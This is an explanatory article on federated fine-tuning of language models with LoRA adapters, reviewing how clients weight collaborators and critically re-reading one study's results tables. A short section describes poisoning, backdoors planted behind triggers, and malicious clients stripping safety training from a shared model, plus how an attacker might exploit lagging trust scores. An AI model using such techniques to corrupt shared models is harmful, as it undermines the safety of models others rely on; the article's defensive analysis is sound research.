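# Choosing whom to trust in federated fine-tuning: weight similarity, validation performance and prediction agreement

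## Federated fine-tuning and the problem of choosing collaborators

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, where typing histories would improve a next-word predictor but are too private to collect in one place. In their scheme, each participating device, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a server the resulting change in the parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates and never receives the data. Clients can also be hospitals or companies.

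The standard rule for combining updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which comes from the same paper. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the clients. Each client makes one or more passes of gradient descent over its own examples and returns the result. The server then averages the results, weighting client k by n_k/n, its share of all the training examples, so a client with 3,000 of 10,000 examples gets a weight of 0.3. Since every client in a round starts from the same model, averaging the finished models is equivalent to averaging the updates. McMahan and colleagues expected upload speeds of 1 MB per second or less. By having clients do more work between exchanges, they cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with exchanging a gradient at every step.

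Averaging two neural networks does not necessarily produce a good one. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of small digit classifiers, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller and more specific dataset, usually provides this shared starting point because all clients begin with the same pretrained model.

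*A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares federated fine-tuning with two alternatives. Pooling all the data on one server works well but often conflicts with privacy law. Training alone is private, but a single owner's data may be too small or too narrow; the survey cites a loss of up to 7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, relative to federated fine-tuning. The obstacle to collaboration is model size. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. Uploading it once at 10 megabits per second would take more than three hours, and by the survey's figures about 30% of edge devices do not reach that speed.

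### LoRA and the cost of an exchange

Most federated systems for language models avoid sending the model at all. They rely on parameter-efficient methods, which train a small number of parameters and leave the rest untouched, and the most popular of these is Low-Rank Adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a weight matrix needs during fine-tuning is simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices. They freeze the pretrained matrix W₀ and compute a layer's output h from its input x as

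h = W₀x + BAx.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. Together, A and B form a LoRA adapter. A maps the input to r numbers, and B maps those numbers to an output of length d. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training starts from exactly the pretrained model.

A 768 by 768 matrix, matching the width of the small language model GPT-2, holds 589,824 numbers. At rank 4, A and B hold 4 × 768 = 3,072 numbers each, or 6,144 in total, about 1% of the original. *Personalized Collaborative Fine-Tuning for On-Device Large Language Models* (Wagner, Fan and Jaggi, 2024) used this rank on the attention and feed-forward layers of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and a full set of adapter weights came to 2.359 MB. At 10 megabits per second, that takes about two seconds to send,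 compared with more than six minutes for the whole model at four bytes per parameter. The saving grows with the size of the model. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file that stores one fine-tuned version from 350 GB to 35 MB.

LoRA reduces the amount of data clients exchange, but each client must still hold the frozen model in memory, which rules out many phones however small the adapter is.

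Wu and colleagues sort current LoRA methods into those where all clients use the same rank, those where weaker devices use lower ranks, and those that fit the adapter to each client's data. The simplest, FedIT, only applies FedAvg to the adapters. More recent work reduces communication further by sharing only part of the adapter. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) tested its method with eight clients, each fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on one language task. The method halved communication relative to FedIT and reached the highest average score. In *FedLoVA*, Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos (2026) train adapters on the query and value projections in each attention layer but send only the value adapters. They report up to 7.8 times less traffic than existing methods, with comparable or better performance.

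### Averaged factors and averaged products

Applying FedAvg to adapters introduces an error that ordinary FedAvg does not have. Each client's update to the model is the product BA, but the server averages A and B separately, and the product of the averages generally differs from the average of the products.

Matrices of size 1 by 1, which are just numbers, are enough to show it. Suppose client 1 has learned B = 1 and A = 3, and client 2 has learned B = 3 and A = 1. Both want to add 3 to the frozen weight, so any sensible average of their wishes is 3. The server, however, averages the B values to 2 and the A values to 2, and adds 4. Multiplying out the averages shows where the difference comes from:

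¼ (B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂) = ¼ (3 + 1 + 9 + 3) = 4.

The two middle terms pair one client's B with the other client's A, a combination that neither client trained. The error can also cancel an update completely. If one client has B = A = 1 and the other has B = A = −1, each client's update is BA = 1, but both factors average to 0, so the combined update is 0.

Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CF-LoRA*, call this a structural aggregation mismatch, and Zhou and Shang (2025), in *ILoRA*, point out that it remains even when all clients use the same rank. The server could average the products instead, but each product is a full 768 by 768 matrix, so the compact form is lost. A common solution is to fix one factor at the same value for all clients. If all clients share the same A, averaging the B matrices and then multiplying by A gives exactly the average of the products. Even if a client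 carefully chooses unequal weights for its partners, averaging both factors still produces the cross terms.

### One model for all, or one for each

The second difficulty is heterogeneity, meaning that clients' data differs in topic, language, quantity and quality. FedAvg produces one global model that has to serve all of these clients. When including another client's update makes a client's model worse, this is called negative transfer.

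Wagner and colleagues measured how much collaboration can hurt. They gave nine clients Wikipedia text in French, Italian and German, with three quarters of each client's text in one language and one quarter in another. Clients that trained alone reached an average perplexity of 40.00. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss; a value of 40 is about the uncertainty of choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.) Under FedAvg the average rose to 52.75, so these clients would have done better not to collaborate. But in the same study, FedAvg improved perplexity from 19.57 to 17.53 for eight clients that held mixtures of Java code and English Wikipedia.

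Surprisingly, programming code and encyclopedia prose made better partners than French and Italian, and vocabulary overlap would not have predicted this. When each client held a single category, the least related clients shared fewer tokens in the code experiment than in the language experiment, yet FedAvg helped in the first and hurt in the second. This may be partly because the code experiment divided eight clients between two categories, while the language experiment divided nine among three, leaving each client with fewer others that held the same kind of data. These results come from one study of one small model, and the size of the effect may well differ for larger ones. They suggest that clients need to measure which collaborators are useful to them, since the label on a dataset is a poor guide.

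Yi and colleagues put the resulting question as "with whom should each client aggregate?" One way to write down an answer is a trust matrix. Its entry w_ij, the trust weight, is the share that client i gives to client j's contribution, and each row sums to one. Client i then changes its own model by the weighted sum Σ_j w_ij Δ_j, where Δ_j is client j's update. An invented example with two French-language clients and one that holds Java code might look like this:

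| | from French 1 | from French 2 | from Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| French 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| French 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Java | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Familiar arrangements are special cases of this matrix. In FedAvg, all rows are identical. A client that trains alone has a 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere in its row. If the clients split into separate groups, as in CF-LoRA, the weights form blocks. The matrix need not be symmetric. In the example, French 2 gives more weight to French 1 than French 1 gives to French 2, which would make sense if French 1 had more data.

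Who fills in the matrix depends on the system. A server that builds one global model needs only one row of weights, and a mistake in that row affects every client. Wagner and colleagues work without a server. The clients send their updates directly to one another, and each computes its own row and builds its own model. A client's misjudgment then harms its own model first, but every client has to judge the others, usually with little data. CF-LoRA is one intermediate design, in which a server groups the clients and maintains a separate adapter for each group.

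### Contributors who do not help

A contribution can deserve a low weight for different reasons. The mildest case is an honest client whose data are sound but unrelated, as the Java client's data are to a French speaker. Its update may be worthless to one client and valuable to another, so it should get a low weight in some rows of the matrix and a high weight in others.

A low-quality client is also honest, but its data or model is bad because of wrong labels, garbled text or a training run that went wrong. Its update benefits nobody, including clients with closely related data. Wu and colleagues count variation in quality as part of heterogeneity and describe aggregation rules that give noisy or unreliable sources less weight. The distinction matters to the client assigning the weights, because a low-quality client can work on exactly the right topic and still do harm.

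Free riders want the finished model without contributing data. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) lists several ways in which they pass for participants. The simplest is to return the model they received, sometimes with a little noise added. Returning it unchanged is equivalent to sending an update of zero, so among five equally weighted clients, one such free rider shrinks each step of the global model by a fifth without changing its direction. This fits the same work's observation that training usually still converges, though to a worse model and to the detriment of those who did contribute. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) describes a subtler free rider, in which one of five simulated clients duplicates a very small amount of data until its dataset matches the average size. FedAvg weights clients only by the amount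 of data they hold, so it cannot distinguish this client from the others.

Poisoners send updates designed to damage the model. Some train normally on malicious data, while others alter the parameters directly. McMahan and colleagues put corrupted updates outside the scope of their work, and FedAvg has no protection against them. Because it averages the clients' updates, a single client that sends large enough numbers can move the result anywhere. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, also covers Byzantine clients, which may send anything, and Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many clients. According to the survey, heterogeneous data weakens the usual defences, because a malicious update stands out less when honest ones already differ widely.

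Some attackers want to degrade the model's general performance, which tends to show up in ordinary tests. Others plant a backdoor, a chosen behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, so the model passes any test that lacks the trigger. Attackers of language models can also target the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) showed that malicious clients could lower the rate of safe responses by as much as 70%, and that the six existing defences they tried recovered at most 4 percentage points. They argue that learning to comply with harmful requests changes the parameters in much the same way as learning to answer ordinary ones, so the malicious updates look like honest ones. In their proposed defence, the server gives the combined model a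 short extra round of safety training, without identifying the malicious clients. This recovered up to 69 percentage points. Without a server, each client would have to do this training itself.

### Signals for setting the weights

Whoever sets the trust weights has to judge the other clients without seeing their data. Wagner and colleagues tested three signals for doing this. Weight similarity compares two clients' parameters or updates, most often by cosine similarity, to check whether training has moved both models in the same direction. Validation performance is the loss of another client's model on data that the judging client has held out from training, which indicates how well that model does the judging client's own task. Prediction agreement measures how close two models' outputs are on the same inputs, usually a shared reference dataset, to check whether the models have learned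 to behave alike even if their parameters differ.

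## Three signals in one protocol and their direct comparison

Wagner and colleagues tested all three signals in the same fine-tuning protocol. They kept the base model, data and local training fixed and changed only the formula for the trust weights.

### One round of the protocol

Each client holds the same frozen copy of GPT-2 and a LoRA adapter of its own. Write θ_i for client i's adapter at the start of a round. The round then has four steps:

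1. Client i trains its adapter on its own data for a number of iterations. The resulting change is its update, Δ_i.
2. The clients send one another their updates, along with whatever else the trust signal requires.
3. Client i gives every client j, itself included, a score s_ij and converts the scores into trust weights.
4. Client i adds the weighted sum of all the updates to its own adapter, so θ_i becomes θ_i + Σ_j w_ij Δ_j.

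The conversion in step 3 is a softmax, which makes every weight positive and makes each row sum to one:

w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik).

The three versions of the protocol differ only in the score.

| Signal | Score s_ij | What client i needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight similarity | cos(θ_i, θ_j) | client j's adapter |
| Validation performance | −L(θ_j; V_i) | client j's adapter and its own held-out data V_i |
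| Prediction agreement | −‖f(θ_i; S) − f(θ_j; S)‖₁ | client j's outputs on the reference data S |

The cosine treats an adapter as one long list of numbers. It is 1 if two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. L is the average next-token loss. The outputs f are logits, the raw scores a model assigns to every token in its vocabulary before converting them to probabilities. The L1 distance between two sets of logits is the sum of the absolute differences. FedFomo had already used the second idea, weighting collaborators by validation loss, and Fan and Jaggi had worked on an earlier method based on the third, prediction consensus.

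A client always agrees perfectly with itself, so under weight similarity and prediction agreement it never gives a partner more weight than it gives itself. Under validation performance it can, because a partner's model may predict the client's held-out text better than the client's own model does, for example when the client has very little data. The difference matters most for a client whose own model is bad, since agreement will favour partners whose models are bad in the same way.

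The softmax makes each validation-based trust weight inversely proportional to the perplexity of that client's model on the judging client's data, because exp(−L) is one divided by the perplexity. A partner with twice the perplexity of another therefore gets half the weight.

### The model scored and the update averaged

As the formulas are written, step 3 scores the adapters from before local training, while step 4 averages the updates that training produces. If all clients start from the same adapter, then in the first round every cosine is 1, every model has the same loss on a given validation set, and every distance between logits is 0. All updates therefore get equal weight whichever signal the clients use, even though the updates may already differ a great deal.

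In later rounds the scores lag one round behind the updates. This probably does honest clients little harm, because their adapters change gradually, but it could matter much more with an attacker. A client whose adapter has scored well gets a high weight for whatever update it sends next. The other clients can lower that weight only in the following round, and only if the damage shows up in the attacker's adapter. If clients send the adapter and the update as separate messages, an attacker could keep reporting a clean adapter while sending harmful updates.

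A second mismatch is that the validation signal evaluates client j's model, whereas client i adds client j's update to its own model. A low loss for θ_j on client i's data does not guarantee that Δ_j will lower the loss of θ_i. Conversely, a partner whose model does poorly on client i's text may still have learned something useful to client i. A more direct test would add Δ_j to θ_i and measure the loss on V_i before and after. This takes about one evaluation per partner, the same as the validation signal.

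### Communication and computation

An update is the same size as an adapter, 2.359 MB. The logits on the reference data came to 40.206 MB, which matches 200 output vectors with one number for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Wagner and colleagues reduced this to 0.560 MB by sending only the largest logits and their positions. They describe the compressed size as 0.014% of the original, but it is 1.4% by their own measurements.

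To use weight similarity or validation performance, a client needs each partner's adapter and update, which total 4.718 MB per partner per round. Prediction agreement needs the update and the compressed logits, which total 2.919 MB. Without compression, that total would be 42.565 MB. The comparison changes with model size, because adapters grow with the number and width of the layers, while logits grow with the vocabulary and the amount of reference text. Wagner and colleagues note that for models with billions of parameters, even uncompressed logits can be smaller than adapters.

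The signals differ more sharply in how much computation they need. Weight similarity takes almost no time because it is a cosine between two adapters. For the validation signal, each client loads every partner's adapter in turn and runs the model on its own held-out data, so nine clients perform 81 evaluations per round. For prediction agreement, each client runs only its own model on the reference data and then compares the resulting numbers, so the nine clients perform nine evaluations in total.

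### How far the softmax separates clients

A small invented example shows how differently the same softmax can distribute weights when it is applied to two kinds of score. Client 1 assigns weights to itself and two others. Client 2 has data similar to client 1's, and client 3 has a different kind of data.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with client 1's adapter | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
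| Trust weight from the cosines | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Loss on client 1's held-out data | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Perplexity | 36.6 | 40.4 | 81.5 |
| Trust weight from the losses | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The exponentials of the three cosines are 2.72, 2.61 and 2.46. Dividing each by their sum, 7.79, gives weights very close to the 0.33 of equal averaging. The cosines rank the clients in the same order as the losses do, but the order has almost no effect on the result. The losses cover a wider range, so weighting by loss gives client 3 less than half of client 1's weight.

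Larger differences between adapters would not help much. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, one weight can be at most e², or about 7.4, times another. Suppose nine clients have adapters that are all perpendicular to one another, so that each pair has a cosine of 0. Each client then gives itself a weight of 0.25 and each of the other eight 0.09, compared with 0.11 under equal averaging. It still takes three quarters of its change from clients whose adapters are perpendicular to its own.

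The usual remedy is for clients to divide the scores by a temperature τ before the softmax. With τ = 0.05, the cosines in the example give weights of about 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09. *FedRAPP* (2026), a later design for adapting the prompts of vision-language models, combines the cosine between two clients' prompt updates with an estimate of each source's reliability, then applies a softmax with a temperature. Its cosine compares changes to the prompts, whereas Wagner and colleagues compare whole adapters.

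A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, even at a low temperature, and this also affects the validation signal. In a group of nine clients, a French client and two others might have models with the same perplexity on French text, while the other six have ten times that perplexity. Each of the six unsuitable models then gets a tenth of the weight of a good one, but together they still hold 17% of the total. *FedPref* (2025), a method for clients that balance several objectives differently, can exclude clients. Its server drops those whose similarity falls below a threshold and scales the remaining weights to sum to one. Without the threshold, dividing the three cosines in the earlier example by their sum would again give about 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31.

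Prediction agreement also has a scaling problem, because an L1 distance has no upper limit and its size depends on whether the differences are summed or averaged. If two models' logits differ by 0.1 on average, the sum over a single vector of 50,257 logits is about 5,000, and a softmax would give practically all the weight to the client itself. With the mean, the distance is 0.1 and the weights are nearly equal. The choice between a sum and a mean therefore acts as a temperature.

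Each of the three formulas combines a signal with its own scaling, and either can make it fail. For weight similarity, there is evidence that the scaling was at least part of the problem. Wagner and colleagues found that it gave all partners nearly the same weight, even when the clients trained for 500 iterations without exchanging anything. They inferred that the clients had learned almost identical adapters, a puzzle about LoRA that the next section discusses. But their plots leave out each client's weight for itself, so nine mutually perpendicular adapters would look just as uniform. When they plotted the same matrices on a much finer scale, the right pattern of collaborators appeared, which shows that the softmax had flattened differences present in the signal. Their conclusion that LoRA weights "are not informative in collaborator selection" under cosine similarity is therefore too strong,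 and how well the signal would work with a suitable temperature remains open.

### The experiment

The experiments used four to nine clients, depending on the dataset, each with a rank-4 adapter on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. One dataset was AG News, which contains news articles on world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology. The others were Wikipedia in French, Italian and German, and a mix of Java code and English Wikipedia. Each client had text from a single category in the high-heterogeneity setting and from a mixture of categories in the low-heterogeneity setting. Clients in the language experiment had about 840,000 training tokens each.

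Wagner and colleagues compared the signals with three baselines: training alone, FedAvg, and FedAvg followed by local fine-tuning on a reserved 10% of the training data. They also added an "oracle", which sets the trust weights from the true composition of each client's data. For each pair of clients, the oracle multiplies their proportions in each category and adds up the results. For example, a client with one quarter German and three quarters French data scores 1/16 + 9/16 = 10/16 with itself. It scores 1/16 with a client that has one quarter German and three quarters Italian, because they share only German, and 6/16 with a client that has three quarters German and one quarter French. Scaled to sum to one, these scores give the first client trust weights of 0.59 for itself, 0.06 for the mostly Italian client and 0.35 for the mostly German one. A real client could not compute these weights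 without knowing what data the others hold.

These are the average test perplexities, with standard deviations in brackets. Lower is better.

| Method | News, low | News, high | Languages, low | Languages, high | Code and Wikipedia, low | Code and Wikipedia, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 30.17 (0.17) | 28.67 (0.13) | 40.00 (0.33) | 40.24 (0.25) | 19.57 (0.23) | 17.56 (0.08) |
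| FedAvg | 31.66 (0.20) | 32.08 (0.13) | 52.75 (0.57) | 53.23 (0.51) | 17.53 (0.19) | 16.68 (0.06) |
| FedAvg, then local fine-tuning | 32.25 (0.20) | 33.74 (0.17) | 48.02 (0.25) | 48.07 (0.18) | 20.17 (0.33) | 18.43 (0.18) |
| Weight similarity | 31.43 (0.35) | 31.93 (0.86) | 45.59 (0.66) | 49.34 (2.46) | 17.57 (0.21) | 16.84 (0.05) |
| Validation performance | 29.75 (0.23) | 28.29 (0.06) | 36.93 (0.17) | 37.20 (0.20) | 17.61 (0.40) | 16.22 (0.17) |
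| Prediction agreement | 29.81 (0.13) | 28.72 (0.27) | 36.70 (0.23) | 36.92 (0.16) | 17.35 (0.18) | 16.23 (0.12) |
| Oracle | 29.56 (0.21) | 28.08 (0.11) | 39.55 (0.19) | 35.96 (0.24) | 17.42 (0.19) | 16.20 (0.05) |

The clearest result is on languages, where validation performance and prediction agreement both lowered perplexity to about 37, compared with 40 for clients that trained alone and 53 under FedAvg. These gaps are many times the standard deviations.

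Elsewhere the benefit is much smaller. The paper states that these two signals "consistently outperform" the baselines across all datasets and scenarios, but the table has two exceptions. On news at high heterogeneity, prediction agreement reached 28.72 and training alone reached 28.67. On code and Wikipedia at low heterogeneity, validation performance reached 17.61 and FedAvg reached 17.53. The signals scored slightly worse in both cases, but the differences are well within the noise, so they should be read only as a lack of improvement over the baseline.

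A client can choose between training alone and joining FedAvg without trust weights. Prediction agreement would improve on the better of those two options by 3.3 points on languages, but by less than half a point everywhere else. On news, the best signal lowered perplexity by a little over 1%. A group of clients would have to decide whether that is worth exchanging adapters every round.

The authors also name prediction agreement as the best of the three signals, but the table does not clearly support this ranking. Prediction agreement has the lower average in three columns and validation performance in the other three, one of them by 0.01. Most gaps are about as large as the standard deviations or smaller. The largest gap is 0.43, in favor of validation performance on news at high heterogeneity.

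The reference data may explain why news was the only dataset on which validation performance had the lower average at both levels of heterogeneity. For news, Wagner and colleagues used synthetic articles generated with ChatGPT. For the other two datasets, they drew the reference data in equal parts from the clients' own distributions. We cannot tell from one dataset whether the synthetic text was the cause, because the news categories are also closer to one another than French is to German. Still, prediction agreement had its strongest results with reference data drawn from the clients' own distributions, which clients with private text might find hard to assemble. Wagner and colleagues suggest using a public dataset from the same domain, or private data with the sensitive parts removed.

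Weight similarity did roughly as well as FedAvg on news and code, as one would expect from nearly equal weights. The paper describes the two methods as performing similarly overall, but on languages weight similarity was better by 7 points at low heterogeneity and by 4 at high heterogeneity, where the results varied widely between runs. Small preferences may add up because the protocol averages updates, not models. If a client gives its own update slightly more weight in every round, nothing pulls its model back towards the others. Clients that trained alone did better still, so the gain was not enough to make collaboration worthwhile.

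The oracle is not a reliable upper limit. At high heterogeneity, where its rule amounts to averaging only with clients that have the same category, it had the lowest perplexity on all three datasets, though validation performance came within 1.3 points of it on each. With mixed languages, however, the oracle's perplexity was 39.55, and both of the better signals beat it by more than 2.5 points. Wagner and colleagues suggest that the best partners may change during training, which a fixed set of weights cannot reflect. Multiplying proportions may also be a poor way to set weights for mixed data. A client that shares a quarter of its text with another might do better giving it far more or far less weight than the formula does.

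Local fine-tuning after FedAvg did badly in part because it used only 10% of the data. With 50%, perplexity fell from 48.02 to 39.79 on mixed languages and from 33.74 to 29.84 on single-category news. These lower values are close to those of clients that trained alone, but still higher than those achieved with validation performance and prediction agreement.

### Adapter size, more data and fewer connections

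Wagner and colleagues repeated the single-language experiment with larger adapters.

| Adapter rank | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 40.24 | 33.15 | 29.14 | 27.41 |
| FedAvg | 53.23 | 48.84 | 42.68 | 40.12 |
| Weight similarity | 49.34 | 48.37 | 40.50 | 34.65 |
| Validation performance | 37.20 | 30.41 | 26.36 | 24.37 |
| Prediction agreement | 36.92 | 30.25 | 26.30 | 24.39 |
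| Oracle | 35.96 | 30.06 | 26.16 | 24.43 |

The two better signals beat training alone by about 3 points at every rank, so their advantage does not depend on the very small adapters of the main experiment. The difference between the two signals shrinks from 0.28 at rank 4 to 0.02 at rank 32, where validation performance is nominally ahead. But adapter size mattered more than collaboration. A client that trained alone at rank 8 reached 33.15, better than any form of collaboration at rank 4. The main experiment used rank 4 because larger adapters took longer to train. A client with spare computing power would do well to try a higher rank before looking for partners.

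With 84 million tokens per client, a hundred times the original amount, clients that trained alone on the language data reached a validation perplexity of 37.80. Validation performance gave 36.17, prediction agreement 35.63, the oracle 35.59 and FedAvg 56.69. The methods ranked in the same order as before. This is the study's best evidence for preferring prediction agreement, because its lead of 0.54 over validation performance is larger than either standard deviation (0.15 and 0.30). The gain from collaboration fell from 3.3 points to 2.2, as expected if partners mainly make up for missing data. The hundredfold increase in data lowered the perplexity of clients training alone by only 2 to 3 points, while doubling the rank lowered it by 7, so the small adapter probably limited performance more than the shortage of text did.

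All of these experiments let every client communicate with every other. In a ring, each client exchanges updates only with its immediate neighbours, which reduces traffic but slows learning. Wagner and colleagues measured how much longer each method had to train in a ring to match its own fully connected result. On mixed languages, validation performance needed 1.1 times as much training and prediction agreement 2.9 times. On single languages, validation performance needed 2.6 times as much, and prediction agreement had not caught up after ten times. The order was reversed on code and Wikipedia. With mixed data, prediction agreement needed 1.2 times as much training and validation performance 1.5 times. With single categories, prediction agreement needed 3.8 times as much, and validation performance never caught up.

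When each client holds a single category of data, its neighbours in the ring may have no data of the same kind. Useful updates from farther away then reach it only through clients that have little reason to give them weight. The methods that failed to catch up still learned, and their final perplexity was about one point higher than in the fully connected network. Neither signal does consistently better, but the results suggest that choosing partners by trust works poorly when the network limits a client to unsuitable ones.

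The trust weights from validation performance jumped from round to round, while those from prediction agreement changed smoothly. The authors suspect that the steadier weights made learning steadier and so improved results. That would fit the language experiments, but the validation signal did slightly better on news despite its less stable weights.

### Limits of the comparison

Every client in the study was honest and had clean data, and the paper leaves the use of trust weights against adversaries to future work. The results therefore show which signals find related data, but not how any of them responds to wrong labels or a poisoned update. The formulas give some reason for caution, because prediction agreement measures only resemblance, and two clients whose models make the same mistakes have a small distance between their logits.

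*Prediction-space knowledge markets for communication-efficient federated learning on multimedia tasks* (2025) adds a measure of quality to the prediction signal. Each client computes the cosine between its own predictions and another client's on the reference data, replaces negative values with zero so that clients with opposed predictions get no weight, and multiplies the result by the other client's accuracy on the same data. A partner with a similarity of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.5 gets an unnormalised weight of 0.45, while one with a similarity of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.9 gets 0.54. This method needs correct labels for the reference data, which the L1 distance does not require.

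The study also measured only next-token prediction, not whether collaboration makes a model better at following instructions. GPT-2 is small and old, and its training data was almost entirely English, so it had a lot to learn about French, Italian and German. A newer model may already know most of what it could learn from its partners. *On-Device Collaborative Language Modeling via a Mixture of Generalists and Specialists* (Fan, Messmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that after a move from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning on multilingual Wikipedia brought negligible improvement. The researchers attribute this to overlap with the more than 15 trillion tokens of Llama's pretraining data, and they had to look for a harder dataset.

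### Later tests and alternatives

The same paper tests the validation signal again in a harder setting, because each of the four clients held a different category of data and none had a partner with the same kind. Fan and Jaggi co-wrote both studies, so this is not an independent replication. In the news experiments, each client trained on one category, and the validation and test data were equal mixtures of all four. The other datasets were Wikipedia in four languages; SlimPajama, which supplied programming questions, code, scientific papers and books; and Common Corpus, which supplied video transcripts, books and public tenders, with patents added from a separate collection.

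| Model and data | Training alone | FedAvg | Validation performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, four languages | 54.38 | 58.80 | 54.53 |
| GPT-2, SlimPajama | 26.95 | 23.27 | 26.99 |
| GPT-2, news with mixed test data | 41.46 | 31.84 | 32.25 |
| Llama 3.2, Common Corpus | 20.19 | 21.95 | 19.65 |
| Llama 3.2, news with mixed test data | 19.96 | 15.86 | 16.84 |

The signal beat both baselines only on Common Corpus, by about half a point. On the four languages it matched training alone, which is reasonable when there are no suitable partners and FedAvg does harm. On news it recovered most of FedAvg's benefit, as the clients needed to learn about all four categories and validation data drawn from all four reflected that need.

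The validation signal failed most clearly on SlimPajama, where FedAvg improved perplexity by almost 4 points and clients that weighted their partners by validation loss gained nothing. The mismatch between the model that is scored and the update that is averaged may have contributed. A model fine-tuned on code predicts novels badly, so the client that holds books gives it a low weight, although some of what it learned evidently helps with books too. Fan and colleagues' own method avoids choosing between whole clients. Each client has one adapter that it shares with everyone and one that it keeps private, and a small trained router sets the mix for each token. This method reached 21.79 on SlimPajama and 47.19 on the four languages, both better than the validation signal, but it was slightly worse on news with GPT-2, at 33.53.

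Another method from the same laboratory comes closer to measuring whether one client's learning helps another. *CoBo* (Hashemi, He and Jaggi, 2024) averages two clients' models, and each client computes the gradient of its own loss at that midpoint, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, a step that lowers one client's loss also lowers the other's, so the clients increase the weight between them; if the gradients conflict, they reduce it. Both clients evaluate the same model, so the comparison does not depend on how far apart their own models have drifted. For language models, the method projects each client's weights so that they are non-negative and sum to one. Unlike a softmax, this projection can set a weight to exactly zero.

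In a test with GPT-2 and four clients, one each for Catalan, Spanish, German and Dutch, this gave a perplexity of 39.28, compared with 41.26 for training alone and 64.84 for FedAvg. All four clients did better than when trained alone, and the Catalan client gave its highest weight to the Spanish one. Hashemi and colleagues did not run the three signals on the same data. Their improvement of about 5% over training alone is not directly comparable with the 8% that Wagner and colleagues found for prediction agreement in their language test, where most clients shared a language with another client.

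Outside language modelling, one later comparison contradicts the ranking of Wagner and colleagues. *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (2026) tests two versions of DAC, a 2022 method in which clients look for partners without a server. One version follows the original and weights a random sample of partners by their models' loss on the client's own data. The other picks a fixed number of partners by the cosine similarity between complete models and averages them equally. The loss-based version was less accurate in all 97 experimental configurations, by 4.2 percentage points on average and by up to 39 on a handwritten-digit task where each client had very few examples. The paper attributes the gap to noise, because a loss measured on a few examples is a poor estimate of a partner's value, whereas the cosine does not depend on those examples.

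The two versions of DAC also differ in how they select and weight partners, so this result, like the softmax comparison, does not isolate the effect of the signal. But selecting a fixed number of partners is one way to avoid the scaling problem. A softmax gives cosines of 0.96 and 0.90 nearly equal weights, while a client that keeps only its best partner needs only their order.

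## Weight similarity as a guide to related clients

Two clients that fine-tune the same model on similar text should change its parameters in similar ways. In the first training step, each client's gradient is an average over its examples, so if both clients draw their text from the same distribution, their gradients differ only by sampling noise. The connection weakens as training continues, because each client computes its next gradient at its own new parameters and small differences can grow. Clients may also use different learning rates or train for different lengths of time. A network can also reach the same behaviour with different parameter values, and LoRA makes this especially easy.

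### Why the trust weights came out nearly equal

Too little training time is not a good explanation for the nearly equal trust weights that Wagner and colleagues got from whole adapters. These trust weights stayed nearly equal through 500 iterations of separate training, or about 50 passes through each client's data. In the main experiments, clients also trained alone for 100 iterations before the first exchange so that their models could diverge.

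The paper describes the resulting adapters as "almost identical" in one place, which would mean that all the cosines are close to 1, and as "almost equally different" in another, which would mean only that the cosines are close to one another. Both cases produce equal trust weights, and the way LoRA starts training could explain either.

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to a full weight matrix. The gradient for B is then GAᵀ, and the gradient for A is BᵀG. Since B starts at zero, the first step changes only B, in a direction that depends on the client's data. A starts to change in the second step, but from random values unrelated to the data, and a cosine similarity over the whole adapter includes those values.

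Suppose A accounts for nine tenths of an adapter's squared length and is still close to its starting value, which all clients share. If two clients' B factors have a cosine of 0.8, their whole adapters have a cosine of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. If the B factors are perpendicular, the adapters' cosine is 0.90. A softmax over these cosines gives the client with the more similar adapter only 1.08 times the weight of the other. If the clients instead start from different random A factors, which are almost perpendicular in high dimensions, the two cosines drop to about 0.08 and 0, but the ratio of the weights is still 1.08.

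The finer-scale plots show the right collaborators, which suggests that the clients shared a starting point. After one step, B is proportional to GAᵀ, a compressed copy of the client's gradient G. Similar gradients therefore give similar B factors if all clients use the same A. But if each client has its own random A, even two clients with identical data get nearly unrelated B factors, and the pattern should disappear.

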